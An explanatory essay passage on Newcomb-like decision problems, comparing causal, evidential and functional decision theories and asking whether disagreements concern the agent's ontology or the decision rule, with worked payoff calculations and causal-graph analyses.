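# Do disagreements about Newcomb-like problems concern what the agent is or how it should choose?

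## The decision problems, the theories and the question

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which someone's choice is evidence about a fact that the choice does not cause. Such problems are studied in decision theory, the part of philosophy concerned with which choice is best for someone with given beliefs and aims. Two people often disagree about what to do because one of them knows a fact that the other does not, such as that a bridge is closed. But people who disagree about a Newcomb-like problem accept every fact in the description and still choose differently.

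The two people may disagree because they hold different views of what the chooser is, and so of how much of the world depends on the choice. Or they may agree about that but rank the options by different formulas. Often we can't tell which from their answers alone.

### Newcomb's problem and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Newcomb's problem as follows. An agent, meaning whoever has to choose, faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has made her prediction and left, so box B is already full or empty when the agent chooses.

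Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). He wrote of "enormous confidence" in the predictor's powers but gave no percentage for her accuracy. He remarked that "to almost everyone, it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but that these people divide almost evenly over what that is. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, which quotes the remark, reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

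In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares put at the front of their paper, an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. They sit in separate rooms without communication, and neither choice has any causal effect on the other. The payoffs are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
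| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent nothing, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin nothing | $1,000 each |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two stories are one problem. In his version of the dilemma, which uses the same sums as Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each may also receive a million, which comes if and only if the partner leaves his own thousand, and nothing the prisoner does now affects whether it comes. Change the condition to "if and only if someone predicted that the prisoner would leave the thousand", and the result is Newcomb's problem. A good way to predict what a person will do is to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and watch what it does. A like-minded partner is such a replica, though usually a rough one. With twins, a case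 that Lewis credits to Nozick, the likeness may be nearly perfect. The prediction could also be made during or after the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it.

### Expected utility, and two ways of supposing an act

Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In both problems one dollar counts as one unit of it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act:

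EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, supposing a) × U(outcome)

A free ticket with one chance in ten of winning $50 therefore has an expected utility of 5. Adherents of all the theories below choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they interpret "supposing a" differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a sensible woman who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An observer who learns that she took the $1 bill may treat her act as evidence and revise his other beliefs to fit it. He will guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Another observer may instead ask what would happen if she took the $1 bill and the rest of the world stayed the same. He will answer that she would be $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100 bill.

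According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it, using ordinary conditional probabilities, P(outcome | a). According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, using probabilities of the form P(outcome | do(a)). The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, represents an intervention that sets the act directly and affects only what is causally downstream of it. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) summarise EDT as choosing the action with the best news value and CDT as choosing the action with the best causal effect.

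The two theories agree in most everyday decisions, because an act is usually evidence only for what it causes, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem. Under EDT, if the agent supposes that she takes one box, the probability that the predictor foresaw this and filled box B is 0.99. If she supposes that she takes both, the probability that box B is full is 0.01.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
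- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her at this point, evidently a slip, since their own figure for the same sum a page later is $990,000.)

Under CDT, the agent assigns a probability p to box B being full. Her choice cannot change what the predictor has already done, so p is the same whether she supposes that she takes one box or both.

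- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the value of p. If p is 0.01, one box is worth $10,000 and two are worth $11,000. If p is 0.99, the values are $990,000 and $991,000. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one, meaning that with the rest of the world held fixed, it is never worse and sometimes better (here, always better). A causal agent who follows her own reasoning will see that the predictor could follow it too, so p is low and she will probably leave with $1,000. She still takes both boxes, because leaving box A behind would not put any money into box B.

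The two theories conflict even when the predictor is far less than 99% reliable. Let q be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever act the agent performs. The evidential agent takes one box when q × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000, or when q is greater than 0.5005. Lewis derived this threshold and concluded that even a very poor replica of the agent is enough. An ordinary fellow prisoner who is not the agent's twin might be similar enough to the agent for the theories to conflict.

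### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). According to FDT, an agent should choose the output that would be best if every instance of its decision function gave it. A decision function is a fixed procedure that takes beliefs and aims as input and outputs an act. Anything that carries out the procedure is an instance of it, just as two calculators of different makes can both carry out addition.

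Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because they compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between each calculator's behaviour and the shared function "subjunctive dependence". They count causal dependence as a special case of it. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator in Paris displays would write something else if the display were different. Correlation alone does not count as subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

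In Newcomb's problem, FDT treats the predictor's accurate model of the agent's decision function as, in effect, the agent's twin. When the functional agent supposes that her function yields "one box", she supposes that the model yields it too and that box B is therefore full with probability 0.99. When she supposes that it yields "two boxes", she supposes that box B is full with probability 0.01. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the evidential agent's, but she doesn't reach them by treating her act as evidence of what the box contains. Like the causal agent, she asks what would happen if something were different, but she varies the output of her decision function rather than the movement of one body.

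This supposition creates a problem. If a function yields "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To ask what would follow if it yielded "two boxes" is to ask about something impossible. A claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of which logical counterfactuals are true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they think the difficulty is technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. MacDermott and colleagues are more troubled by it, because they think nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn from observation and experiment what would follow from a different output.

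### Policies and updatelessness

Agents can also differ, whichever of these theories they follow, in whether they rank acts or policies. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. An ordinary agent ranks acts by their value after observing, while an updateless agent ranks whole policies by their value before any observation.

The difference shows when box B in Newcomb's problem is transparent too. In this version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. Under both CDT and EDT, as ordinary agents apply them, an agent who sees the million should take both boxes, since she knows the million is there and taking both gets her an extra $1,000. But someone who has not yet looked can compare two policies.

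- Take both boxes whatever is in them: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- Take box B alone if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

MacDermott and colleagues use this comparison to motivate updatelessness. Before looking, any of these agents would bind herself to the second policy if she could. The updateless agent follows that policy without having bound herself, so she leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

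Writers differ on whether FDT is updateless by definition. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) is a published conversation between staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper. In it, Abram Demski said that FDT may or may not be updateless. MacDermott and colleagues use "FDT" without a qualifier to mean the updateless version. The difference doesn't matter in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither twin observes anything relevant before choosing, so ranking policies instead of acts does not change what either should do. The dilemma is therefore a cleaner case than Newcomb's problem for asking what else the parties disagree about.

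### The agent and the rule

Suppose the manager of a bakery is thinking of cutting the price of bread. Her shop is one of four that a chain owns in the same town. If she alone cuts the price, her shop draws customers from the other three and earns $200 a week more. If all four cut it, no shop draws customers from another and each earns $300 a week less. A manager who thinks she is setting the price for her shop alone, and expects the other shops to keep their prices, will make the cut, while one who thinks she is setting the price for the whole chain will not. Both want the highest expected profit for the shop, but they differ over what the decision covers.

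Now suppose two managers agree that the decision covers one shop, and both are unsure how customers will respond. One sets the price with the best average result, while the other sets the price whose worst possible week is least bad. They see their situation the same way but choose by different methods.

An agent ontology ("ontology" for short) is an account of what the deciding agent is and what varies with its choice. A decision rule is the formula that ranks the options, given the ontology, the probabilities and the utilities. The managers who disagreed about the price list differed in ontology, while those who disagreed about averages and worst weeks differed in decision rule.

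A phone call to head office would settle whether the bakery manager decides for one shop or for four, which makes the example easier in one respect than the philosophical cases. In the twins' case, both sides already agree on everything such an inquiry could establish, including that there are two bodies in two rooms and one way of reasoning.

There are two main candidates for what the agent is in Newcomb-like problems. On the physical ontology, the agent is one physical thing, and its choice settles only what that thing does and causes. On the algorithmic ontology, the agent is a computation, and its choice settles what every instance of that computation does. MacDermott and colleagues describe the difference in everyday terms as choosing for oneself, here and now, versus choosing for everyone like oneself in situations like this one. In the 2021 exchange, Scott Garrabrant, also of the Machine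 Intelligence Research Institute, described it as "I am an algorithm" versus "I am a physical object", and suggested that most decision theorists had never really considered the algorithmic view. He treated this distinction as one axis of a grid of theories, separate from the choice between causal and evidential reasoning.

The algorithmic ontology is less strange than it can sound, because those who hold it can accept that agents cannot exchange their computation for another one. In the same conversation, Demski said that you cannot change your whole algorithm but do have control over your policy, and that the central idea is to "think as if you have control over all your instances". From its own perspective, the agent still has to decide which output the computation gives.

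On this view, each familiar name refers to an ontology combined with a decision rule. Philosophers usually assume the physical ontology when they state CDT and EDT, but seldom mention it. FDT combines the algorithmic ontology with a rule that closely resembles CDT's.

### One verdict by two routes

A verdict is a judgment about what to do in a particular decision problem. For example, Anna and Ben give the same verdict on the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma if both say to cooperate.

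Anna holds the algorithmic ontology. "I am both of us," she says. She thinks the reasoning in the other room is the same reasoning she is carrying out, so it will reach the same conclusion. She therefore ignores the two outcomes in which the twins choose differently. She gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

Ben holds the physical ontology and follows EDT. He thinks Anna's explanation is false because the man in the other room is a different person, who will make his own choice and whom Ben cannot affect. But Ben regards his own choice as evidence of the other man's. If he is 99% confident that they will choose alike, cooperating has an expected utility of $990,000 and defecting $11,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem. As his confidence approaches certainty, his figures approach Anna's.

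Lewis defects, and he would do so however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are that they will decide alike. He reasons that his choice cannot change the other prisoner's, and that defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the probability that the other cooperates. Ben agrees with Lewis about what a prisoner is, but agrees with Anna that a prisoner should cooperate. If Ben tries to persuade Lewis, they will argue about whether evidence about things one cannot influence should count in a choice. Anna could accept everything Lewis believes about that and still cooperate, because she thinks she can influence her twin's choice.

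Many people who cooperate are in neither Anna's position nor Ben's. They find it obvious that one should cooperate with an exact twin, but have no reason ready. This is a verdict-level intuition, a strong sense that an act is right in a case, held apart from any stated reason for it. Anna's ontology or Ben's rule would explain the intuition. The intuition alone doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a liking for cooperation that has nothing to do with twins.

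According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and Nozick heard about it through the mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick's 1969 essay presented it as a conflict between maximising expected utility and avoiding dominated acts. The question of what the agent is became a separate subject in online forums, starting with an exchange in August 2021, and was still open in 2026. That year, DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* objected to starting from a verdict and using it to justify claims about how to decide, and *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* made the complaint in its title.

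Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of FDT that functional agents cooperate in the twins' case and get a thousand times as much as causal agents do. A critic may reply that theories with different accounts of the agent are not answering the same problem and have no common measure. Neither side can get far without answering two questions. Can we divide an intuition about a case into a part about the agent and a part about the rule? And when people accept all the same facts but disagree about the case, does their disagreement show whether the mistake is about the agent or about the rule?

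## Writing the ontology and the decision rule down separately

The bakery managers could find out what they disagree about if each wrote down, separately, which shops' prices change when she sets hers and how she compares the possible results. MacDermott and colleagues do something similar for Newcomb-like problems, drawing what depends on what as a causal graph and writing the decision rule as a formula to apply to the graph. If the separation works, we can change either the graph or the formula while keeping the other fixed, and see which change alters the verdict.

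### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for things that can vary. An arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its values, depending on the values of the nodes with arrows into it. To find the probability of a complete description of what happens, we take the entry from each table that matches the description and multiply them together.

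Take a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms, so one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. No arrow joins the needle and the storm. Suppose that the pressure is low on one day in five, that the needle falls on exactly those days, and that half of them bring a storm while the other days never do. Then:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

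A man who sees that the needle has fallen conditions on it. He throws out the days on which it stays up, and half of the remaining days are stormy, so P(storm | needle falls) = 0.5. If he pushes the needle down with his finger, he intervenes on it. The needle's position no longer depends on the pressure, so he deletes the arrow between them and the middle factor of the product. The chance of a storm is then the same as on any day, so P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.1.

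Conditioning requires only the joint probability of each combination of values, so any graph that yields those probabilities will do, whichever way its arrows point. An evidentialist may therefore draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the act to the prediction, although the act does not cause the prediction. A graph for interventions needs causal arrows, so it cannot contain that one. The reverse arrow is also wrong, because changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. The graph needs a common cause of the act and the prediction, such as the agent's predisposition to take one box or two.

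### A node for the policy

MacDermott and colleagues replace the predisposition with something more systematic. In what they call a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary node has a second node attached, its mechanism, which determines the ordinary node's table of probabilities. The mechanism of a barometer needle would be the spring and gearing that make it respond to pressure as it does. The mechanism of an act is the agent's policy. (They also call this node the "decision rule", by which they mean the plan that turns observations into acts and not the formula for choosing a plan.)

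In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the act. Another runs from the policy to the mechanism of the prediction, because what the predictor expects depends on the kind of agent she has studied. The prediction and the act together determine the payoff. An agent can now do three different things with the graph:

- She can condition on her act. Supposing that she takes one box tells her something about her policy, and so about the prediction.
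- She can intervene on her act. This cuts the arrow from policy to act, so the supposition tells her nothing about the prediction.
- She can intervene on her policy. Her act and the prediction both lie downstream of it, so both change.

Each operation corresponds to a different study. For the first, a researcher could watch many agents face the boxes and record what they did and what they received. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, nearly all the one-boxers leave with the million. For the second, he would assign acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Box B would then be full equally often for those he told to take one box and those he told to take both. For the third, he would assign policies at random before the predictor studied the agents, and nearly all the one-boxers would again get the million. The third study gives the same result as the first, but it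 is an experiment on causes, and it does not require the agent to be a computation.

### Two graphs of the twins' case

In the version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma that MacDermott and colleagues use, the twins are programs with identical source code. The agent knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both, but she can find out which policy only by deciding. MacDermott and colleagues point out that specifying a causal model requires saying how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, though this is usually too obvious to mention. In the twins' case, intervening on the agent's policy could mean two different things, and they produce different graphs.

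- Physical graph: source code → agent's policy → agent's act, and source code → twin's policy → twin's act
- Logical graph: agent's policy → agent's act, and agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's act

In both graphs, arrows run from the two acts to the payoff. In the physical graph, intervening on the agent's policy changes the result of one compilation on one machine. The source code explains why the twins' policies match, but changing one policy does not change the other. In the logical graph, intervening on the policy changes how the code compiles on every machine that compiles it, so the twin's policy changes too. The arrow from one policy to the other does not represent a signal between the rooms. Nobody can yet say how to test for such an arrow, and it is doubtful whether to draw one at all when the copy is imperfect.

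Suppose the twins are exactly alike and the payoffs are those in the earlier table. On the physical graph, the causal rule gives the same sums as in Newcomb's problem. Whatever probability p the agent assigns to her twin's cooperating, defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. The result is the same whether she intervenes on her act or on her policy, because neither affects her twin's act.

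On the logical graph, a causal agent who intervenes on her policy changes both acts at once. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she cooperates.

The evidential agent conditions on her own act. On the physical graph, her cooperating is evidence about her policy, then about the source code, and so about her twin. On the logical graph, it is evidence about her policy and then directly about her twin's. She gets $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting on either graph.

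| | Physical graph | Logical graph |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal rule** | Defect (by $1,000, whatever p is) | Cooperate ($1,000,000 against $1,000) |
| **Evidential rule** | Cooperate ($1,000,000 against $1,000) | Cooperate ($1,000,000 against $1,000) |

The evidential figures agree because both graphs fit the same joint probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain that both will make the same choice, and thinks cooperation and defection equally likely. Either a common source or an arrow from one policy to the other could produce that pattern. Conditioning uses only the joint probabilities, so an evidential agent doesn't need to know which graph is right. A causal agent does, because intervening breaks some connections and preserves others.

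If someone uses one of these four combinations and defects, she must hold the physical ontology and follow the causal rule, which is Lewis's position. If she cooperates, she could be using any of the other three. If an observer starts by giving each combination a probability of one quarter and then learns that she cooperates, he gives each of the remaining three a probability of one third. His probabilities for the algorithmic ontology and for the evidential rule each rise from one half to two thirds, so her cooperation supports Anna's and Ben's explanations of the verdict equally.

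The separation is slightly less clean than it looks in the table. Suppose a causal agent draws the logical graph but intervenes on her act, as the usual formula for CDT prescribes. This cuts the arrow from her policy to her act, so her twin's policy doesn't change, and she defects. To get cooperation, she must either intervene on her policy or reverse the arrow so that choosing an act changes the policy behind it. MacDermott and colleagues do the first for standard FDT and suggest the second for a variant that ranks acts. The ontology therefore includes which node the agent treats as the thing she is choosing, as well as the arrows between the twins.

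### Transparent Newcomb

Choosing a policy can also change a verdict when the ontology stays the same, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Its graph has an extra arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees whether box B is full before she chooses. Her policy therefore specifies one act for a full box and one for an empty box.

Causal and evidential agents both take the extra $1,000 here, although before looking they would have committed to leaving it. The evidential agent leaves it in the original problem, but here she already knows the prediction, so her choice no longer gives her evidence about it.

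To act as she would have bound herself to act, an agent must choose among policies and stop conditioning on what she sees. If she makes only the first change, she still compares the policies assuming that box B is full, so taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection". They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy, while still conditioning on observations, differs from choosing an act. However, the original Newcomb's problem seems to be one for a causal agent. She observes nothing relevant, yet she takes both boxes if she intervenes on her act and one box if she intervenes on her policy.

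The FDT formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper gives the same result but derives it differently. When their agent sees a full box, she varies only her decision function's output for the input "full" and holds its output for "empty" fixed, rather than ranking complete policies. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty.

- Leave the $1,000 when box B is full: $990,000 + q × $10
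- Take both when box B is full: $10,010 + q × $990

The first sum is larger for every q. If q is 1, the sums are the familiar $990,010 and $11,000. In both, she uses the probabilities from before she looked, although she can now see the million. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor probably left box B empty and that her body never received the instruction.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 there. She detects lies with 99% accuracy but cannot make him pay. Once he is in the city, he gains nothing by paying, so a causal or evidential agent keeps the money. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. The rescue corresponds to the million and the payment to the $1,000 in box A.

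A causal agent with the physical ontology can also leave the $1,000 here if she is updateless, so the functional agent's behaviour need not come from her belief that she is an algorithm. The predictor studied the causal agent before filling the box, so an ordinary causal arrow runs from her policy to the prediction, and the physical and logical graphs of the problem are the same. She defects against her twin because no such arrow runs from her policy to her twin's. An agent with the algorithmic ontology who follows the causal rule but is not updateless cooperates with her twin and takes both transparent boxes.

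The wording of the transparent problem also matters. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, but the problem doesn't specify what the agent will see when choosing. An agent could then resolve to take one box if box B is empty and both if it is full. Any prediction would be wrong, so the description of the predictor could not be true. The graph would contain a cycle, because the act and the prediction would depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the policy, so the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

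### Eight theories, twelve or six

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant arranged these three choices as the axes of a cube: algorithm or physical object, causal or evidential, and updateless or "updateful" (his word for ordinary agents, who rank acts after observing). Most of the eight positions already have names. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, from 2010. The updateless axis is named after updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

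| | Physical ontology | Algorithmic ontology |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal, updateful** | CDT | TDT |
| **Causal, updateless** | Updateless CDT | FDT, as formalised in 2017 |
| **Evidential, updateful** | EDT | No usual name |
| **Evidential, updateless** | Updateless EDT | UDT, as Dai intended it |

FDT is thus updateless CDT in an algorithmic ontology. MacDermott and colleagues define it in nearly those terms, as a version of CDT that chooses policies and uses a logical notion of causation. Defenders of FDT and CDT are therefore arguing about updatelessness when they discuss the transparent boxes and about ontology when they discuss the twins.

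Joe Carlsmith, who took part in the 2021 exchange for Open Philanthropy, was unsure whether there were really three axes. He had been treating FDT simply as updateless CDT, and he asked whether regarding oneself as an algorithm came to anything more than evaluating policies instead of acts. Demski replied that it did. Someone can accept that she controls all her instances without seeing that she controls a policy. Such a person might handle Newcomb's problem correctly but be confused by the transparent version, because she is looking for a prediction of her act when the predictor is responding to her policy. Demski said that he thought this state had once been common on the forum LessWrong. He suggested dividing the ontology axis into three:

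- I am my one instance, and I evaluate what it does.
- I am all my instances, and I evaluate an act for all of them together.
- I am my policy, and I evaluate policies.

With the other two axes unchanged, this makes twelve positions. Evaluating policies is not the same as being updateless. When Carlsmith asked for a case that separates the two, Demski named counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth about $4,950. But an agent who has updated on seeing tails loses $100 by paying, whether she compares acts or policies. An agent following TDT refuses to pay. Demski thought TDT included the idea of controlling a policy but lacked updatelessness.

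MacDermott and colleagues reduce the grid to six theories. They give the evidential theories no separate ontology, and they combine choosing a policy with ignoring observations on the updateless axis. For the three problems they obtain these verdicts:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
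| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(They write that no updateful form of FDT had appeared before, apart from some resemblance to a proposal by Wolfgang Spohn, but Demski had said in 2021 that TDT is basically that theory.)

In the original problem, CDT recommends two boxes and the other five theories recommend one, so we can identify a two-boxer's theory but learn very little about a one-boxer. Even someone's verdicts on all three problems may not identify her theory, because EDT gives the same verdicts as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT the same as FDT. Within each pair, one theory combines an evidential rule with no particular ontology and the other combines a causal rule with the algorithmic ontology, which is the same ambiguity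 as between Ben and Anna. If we add the transparent boxes to the twins, we can learn whether a cooperator is updateless, but not which theory in the pair she holds.

The two reclassifications also treat the choice between acts and policies differently. Demski counts it as part of what the agent is, while MacDermott and colleagues count it as part of being updateless. Two people who agree that an agent should evaluate policies could therefore disagree about whether this is a claim about ontology.

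### Whether the ontology is a separate component

MacDermott and colleagues drop two positions because evidence about what I decide here and now is also evidence about what agents like me decide in situations like mine, and vice versa. Ben and an evidentialist who says "I am both of us" therefore use the same probabilities and reach the same figures.

They note one possible exception, the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for avoiding cancer. Someone who treats her smoking as a sign of the lesion refrains. Dai's theory, which is meant to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, seems to recommend smoking, while updateless EDT seems to recommend refraining. Here the ontology may affect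 an evidentialist's choice. If she conditions on the output of her reasoning, she may say that people who smoke because a decision theory recommends it are unlike the smokers in the statistics, so her smoking is not a sign of the lesion.

This is weak evidence for a separate axis. An evidentialist with the physical ontology can make almost the same reply, since she too can notice that she has reasoned her way to smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused, partly because it requires the agent not to know her own desires. MacDermott and colleagues respond to the exception by classifying Dai's theory as causal in the logical sense, despite his intention. That keeps their scheme at six theories, but it redescribes the one that had seemed not to fit.

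They therefore treat the ontological question as a choice that only a causal agent has to make, between physical and logical notions of causation. They claim that their axes are simpler than Garrabrant's and fit the existing names better, but not that the axes are more fundamental.

One could instead remove the ontology from decision theory. We would first decide what an agent is, on whatever grounds are appropriate, and then compare decision rules using that one account. On this view, a causal agent who defects against her twin and a functional agent who cooperates follow the same rule. Both maximise expected utility under an intervention, and they differ only in what they think the intervention changes. How we classify the ontology does not affect the mathematics, but it determines whether someone who argues for the logical graph is doing decision theory or metaphysics, and so what kind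 of argument she should offer.

Neither classification settles how much someone commits to by drawing the logical graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of a logical object behind the two acts only to simplify their exposition, and that they take no position on whether computations exist in their own right. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* rejects this neutrality and says that, on the most natural reading of their graphs, the agent may literally be an abstract computation upstream of the physical world. One commenter replied that someone could have ordinary beliefs about what exists and still judge acts in an unusual way, for example by whether they belong to the most successful strategy.

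If the reader is right, the logical graph could be a method of calculation for some people and a description of themselves for others. An agent ontology covers both what the agent is and what varies with its choice, but the graph records only what varies. Two people could therefore draw the same arrows, use the same formula and reach the same verdicts while disagreeing about what the agent is.

It may be possible to reclassify updatelessness in the same way. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests treating the puzzling recommendations as something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. Someone who accepted this could leave the $1,000 beside the full box and still think CDT is right about which act has the best effects.

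### What "FDT" refers to

People also dispute whether FDT was supposed to include a causal rule. Carlsmith had understood the 2017 paper to favor counterfactuals over conditionals, because it applies Pearl's "do" operator to graphs. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the 2021 exchange that the intention had been "yes algorithm, yes updateless, agnostic about counterfactuals-vs-conditionals". He said that the paper used a version with counterfactuals because its authors expected philosophers to find it easier to follow, and that it had failed to make clear that versions with conditionals were allowed.

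Bensinger also passed on a comment from Soares, who recalled that Dai declined to be a co-author partly because Dai did not endorse the paper's focus on causal graphs and hoped for an approach based on conditioning. In that approach, the agent would be uncertain about logical facts and would condition on her algorithm producing a particular output. Soares said that he had tried to make the formalism general enough to allow Dai's approach, although he disagreed with Dai about it, and that the paper emphasized other things.

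The paper supports both accounts to some extent. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares write out an evidential version of FDT, which maximises expected utility conditional on the function having a given output. They set it aside because they have no definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence. But in the main text they call FDT a cousin of CDT and say that it achieves cooperation in a very different way from EDT. A philosopher who had read only the paper would reasonably conclude, as Carlsmith did, that FDT includes a causal rule.

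The participants also disagreed about whether FDT requires updatelessness. Demski took FDT to be a general framework that could include TDT, while Bensinger thought it was never meant to be that broad. So someone who says she accepts FDT may be telling us only her ontology, if she uses the term as Demski does. If she uses it as Bensinger does, she is also telling us that she is updateless. Her statement specifies her decision rule as well only if she uses the term as MacDermott and colleagues do.

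## Checking whether both sides describe the same causal situation

Two people can follow the same decision rule, hold the same view of what an agent is, and still disagree about Newcomb's problem because they have imagined different predictors. The story allows one to picture a psychologist who interviewed the agent last week and the other to picture something closer to an oracle. Before we trace a disagreement to their views of the agent or their decision rules, we need to ask each person how the prediction was made and what exactly the 99% accuracy figure measures.

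### Details the story leaves out

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit (1972), in *Newcomb's paradox revisited*, asked whether the contents of box B are independent of the choice. Independence is a premise of the dominance argument. Bar-Hillel and Margalit thought the predictor's record was evidence against it, and concluded that the agent should take one box. They argued that the agent can do no better than act as if the choice caused the contents, though they did not claim that it does. Someone who attributes the record to luck can still treat the contents as independent and take both boxes.

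Isaac Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's Many Problems*, objected that a record of success does not establish the probability of each prediction given each choice, which the evidential calculation requires. The record may show only how often each kind of prediction came true, which can be a very different number. Suppose a predictor has studied 100 million people and 99% of her predictions of each kind were correct, but she predicted one-boxing for only 100 people. Then about a million people one-boxed, and she predicted it for only 99 of them.

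- Of the 100 people she expected to take one box, 99 did so and found the million.
- Of the other 99,999,900, whom she expected to take both, 1% took one box. That is 999,999 people, and they found nothing.

Only about one in ten thousand one-boxers became a millionaire. For an evidential agent, taking one box is therefore worth about $99 and taking both is worth slightly more than $1,000, so she takes both. The earlier calculations assumed that the prediction is right 99% of the time both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Two evidentialists could disagree about which choice is better simply because only one of them made that assumption.

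J. L. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, asked how the predictor gets it right. If the predictor is a conjuror who slips the money in or out after seeing what the agent does, or if the choice somehow affects the past, the agent should take one box. If the choice can't affect the contents, the agent should take both. (The agent might also be a simulation that the predictor is running, so that her choice comes before anyone fills the box.) A causal decision theorist can accept all of this without changing her rule, because taking one box from the conjuror causes the million dollars to be in it.

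A predictor could also be right by interfering with the agent instead of the box. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes a predictor who foresees the decision from one who makes the agent decide as predicted. It claims that the causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only about the first. A gene that influences the choice is equivalent to a predictor who interferes, so on this view the two theories do not disagree about the smoking lesion problem.

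### Whether the two camps are playing different games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argued that people who choose differently in Newcomb's problem are playing different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. The probability of any combination of choice and prediction factors in two ways:

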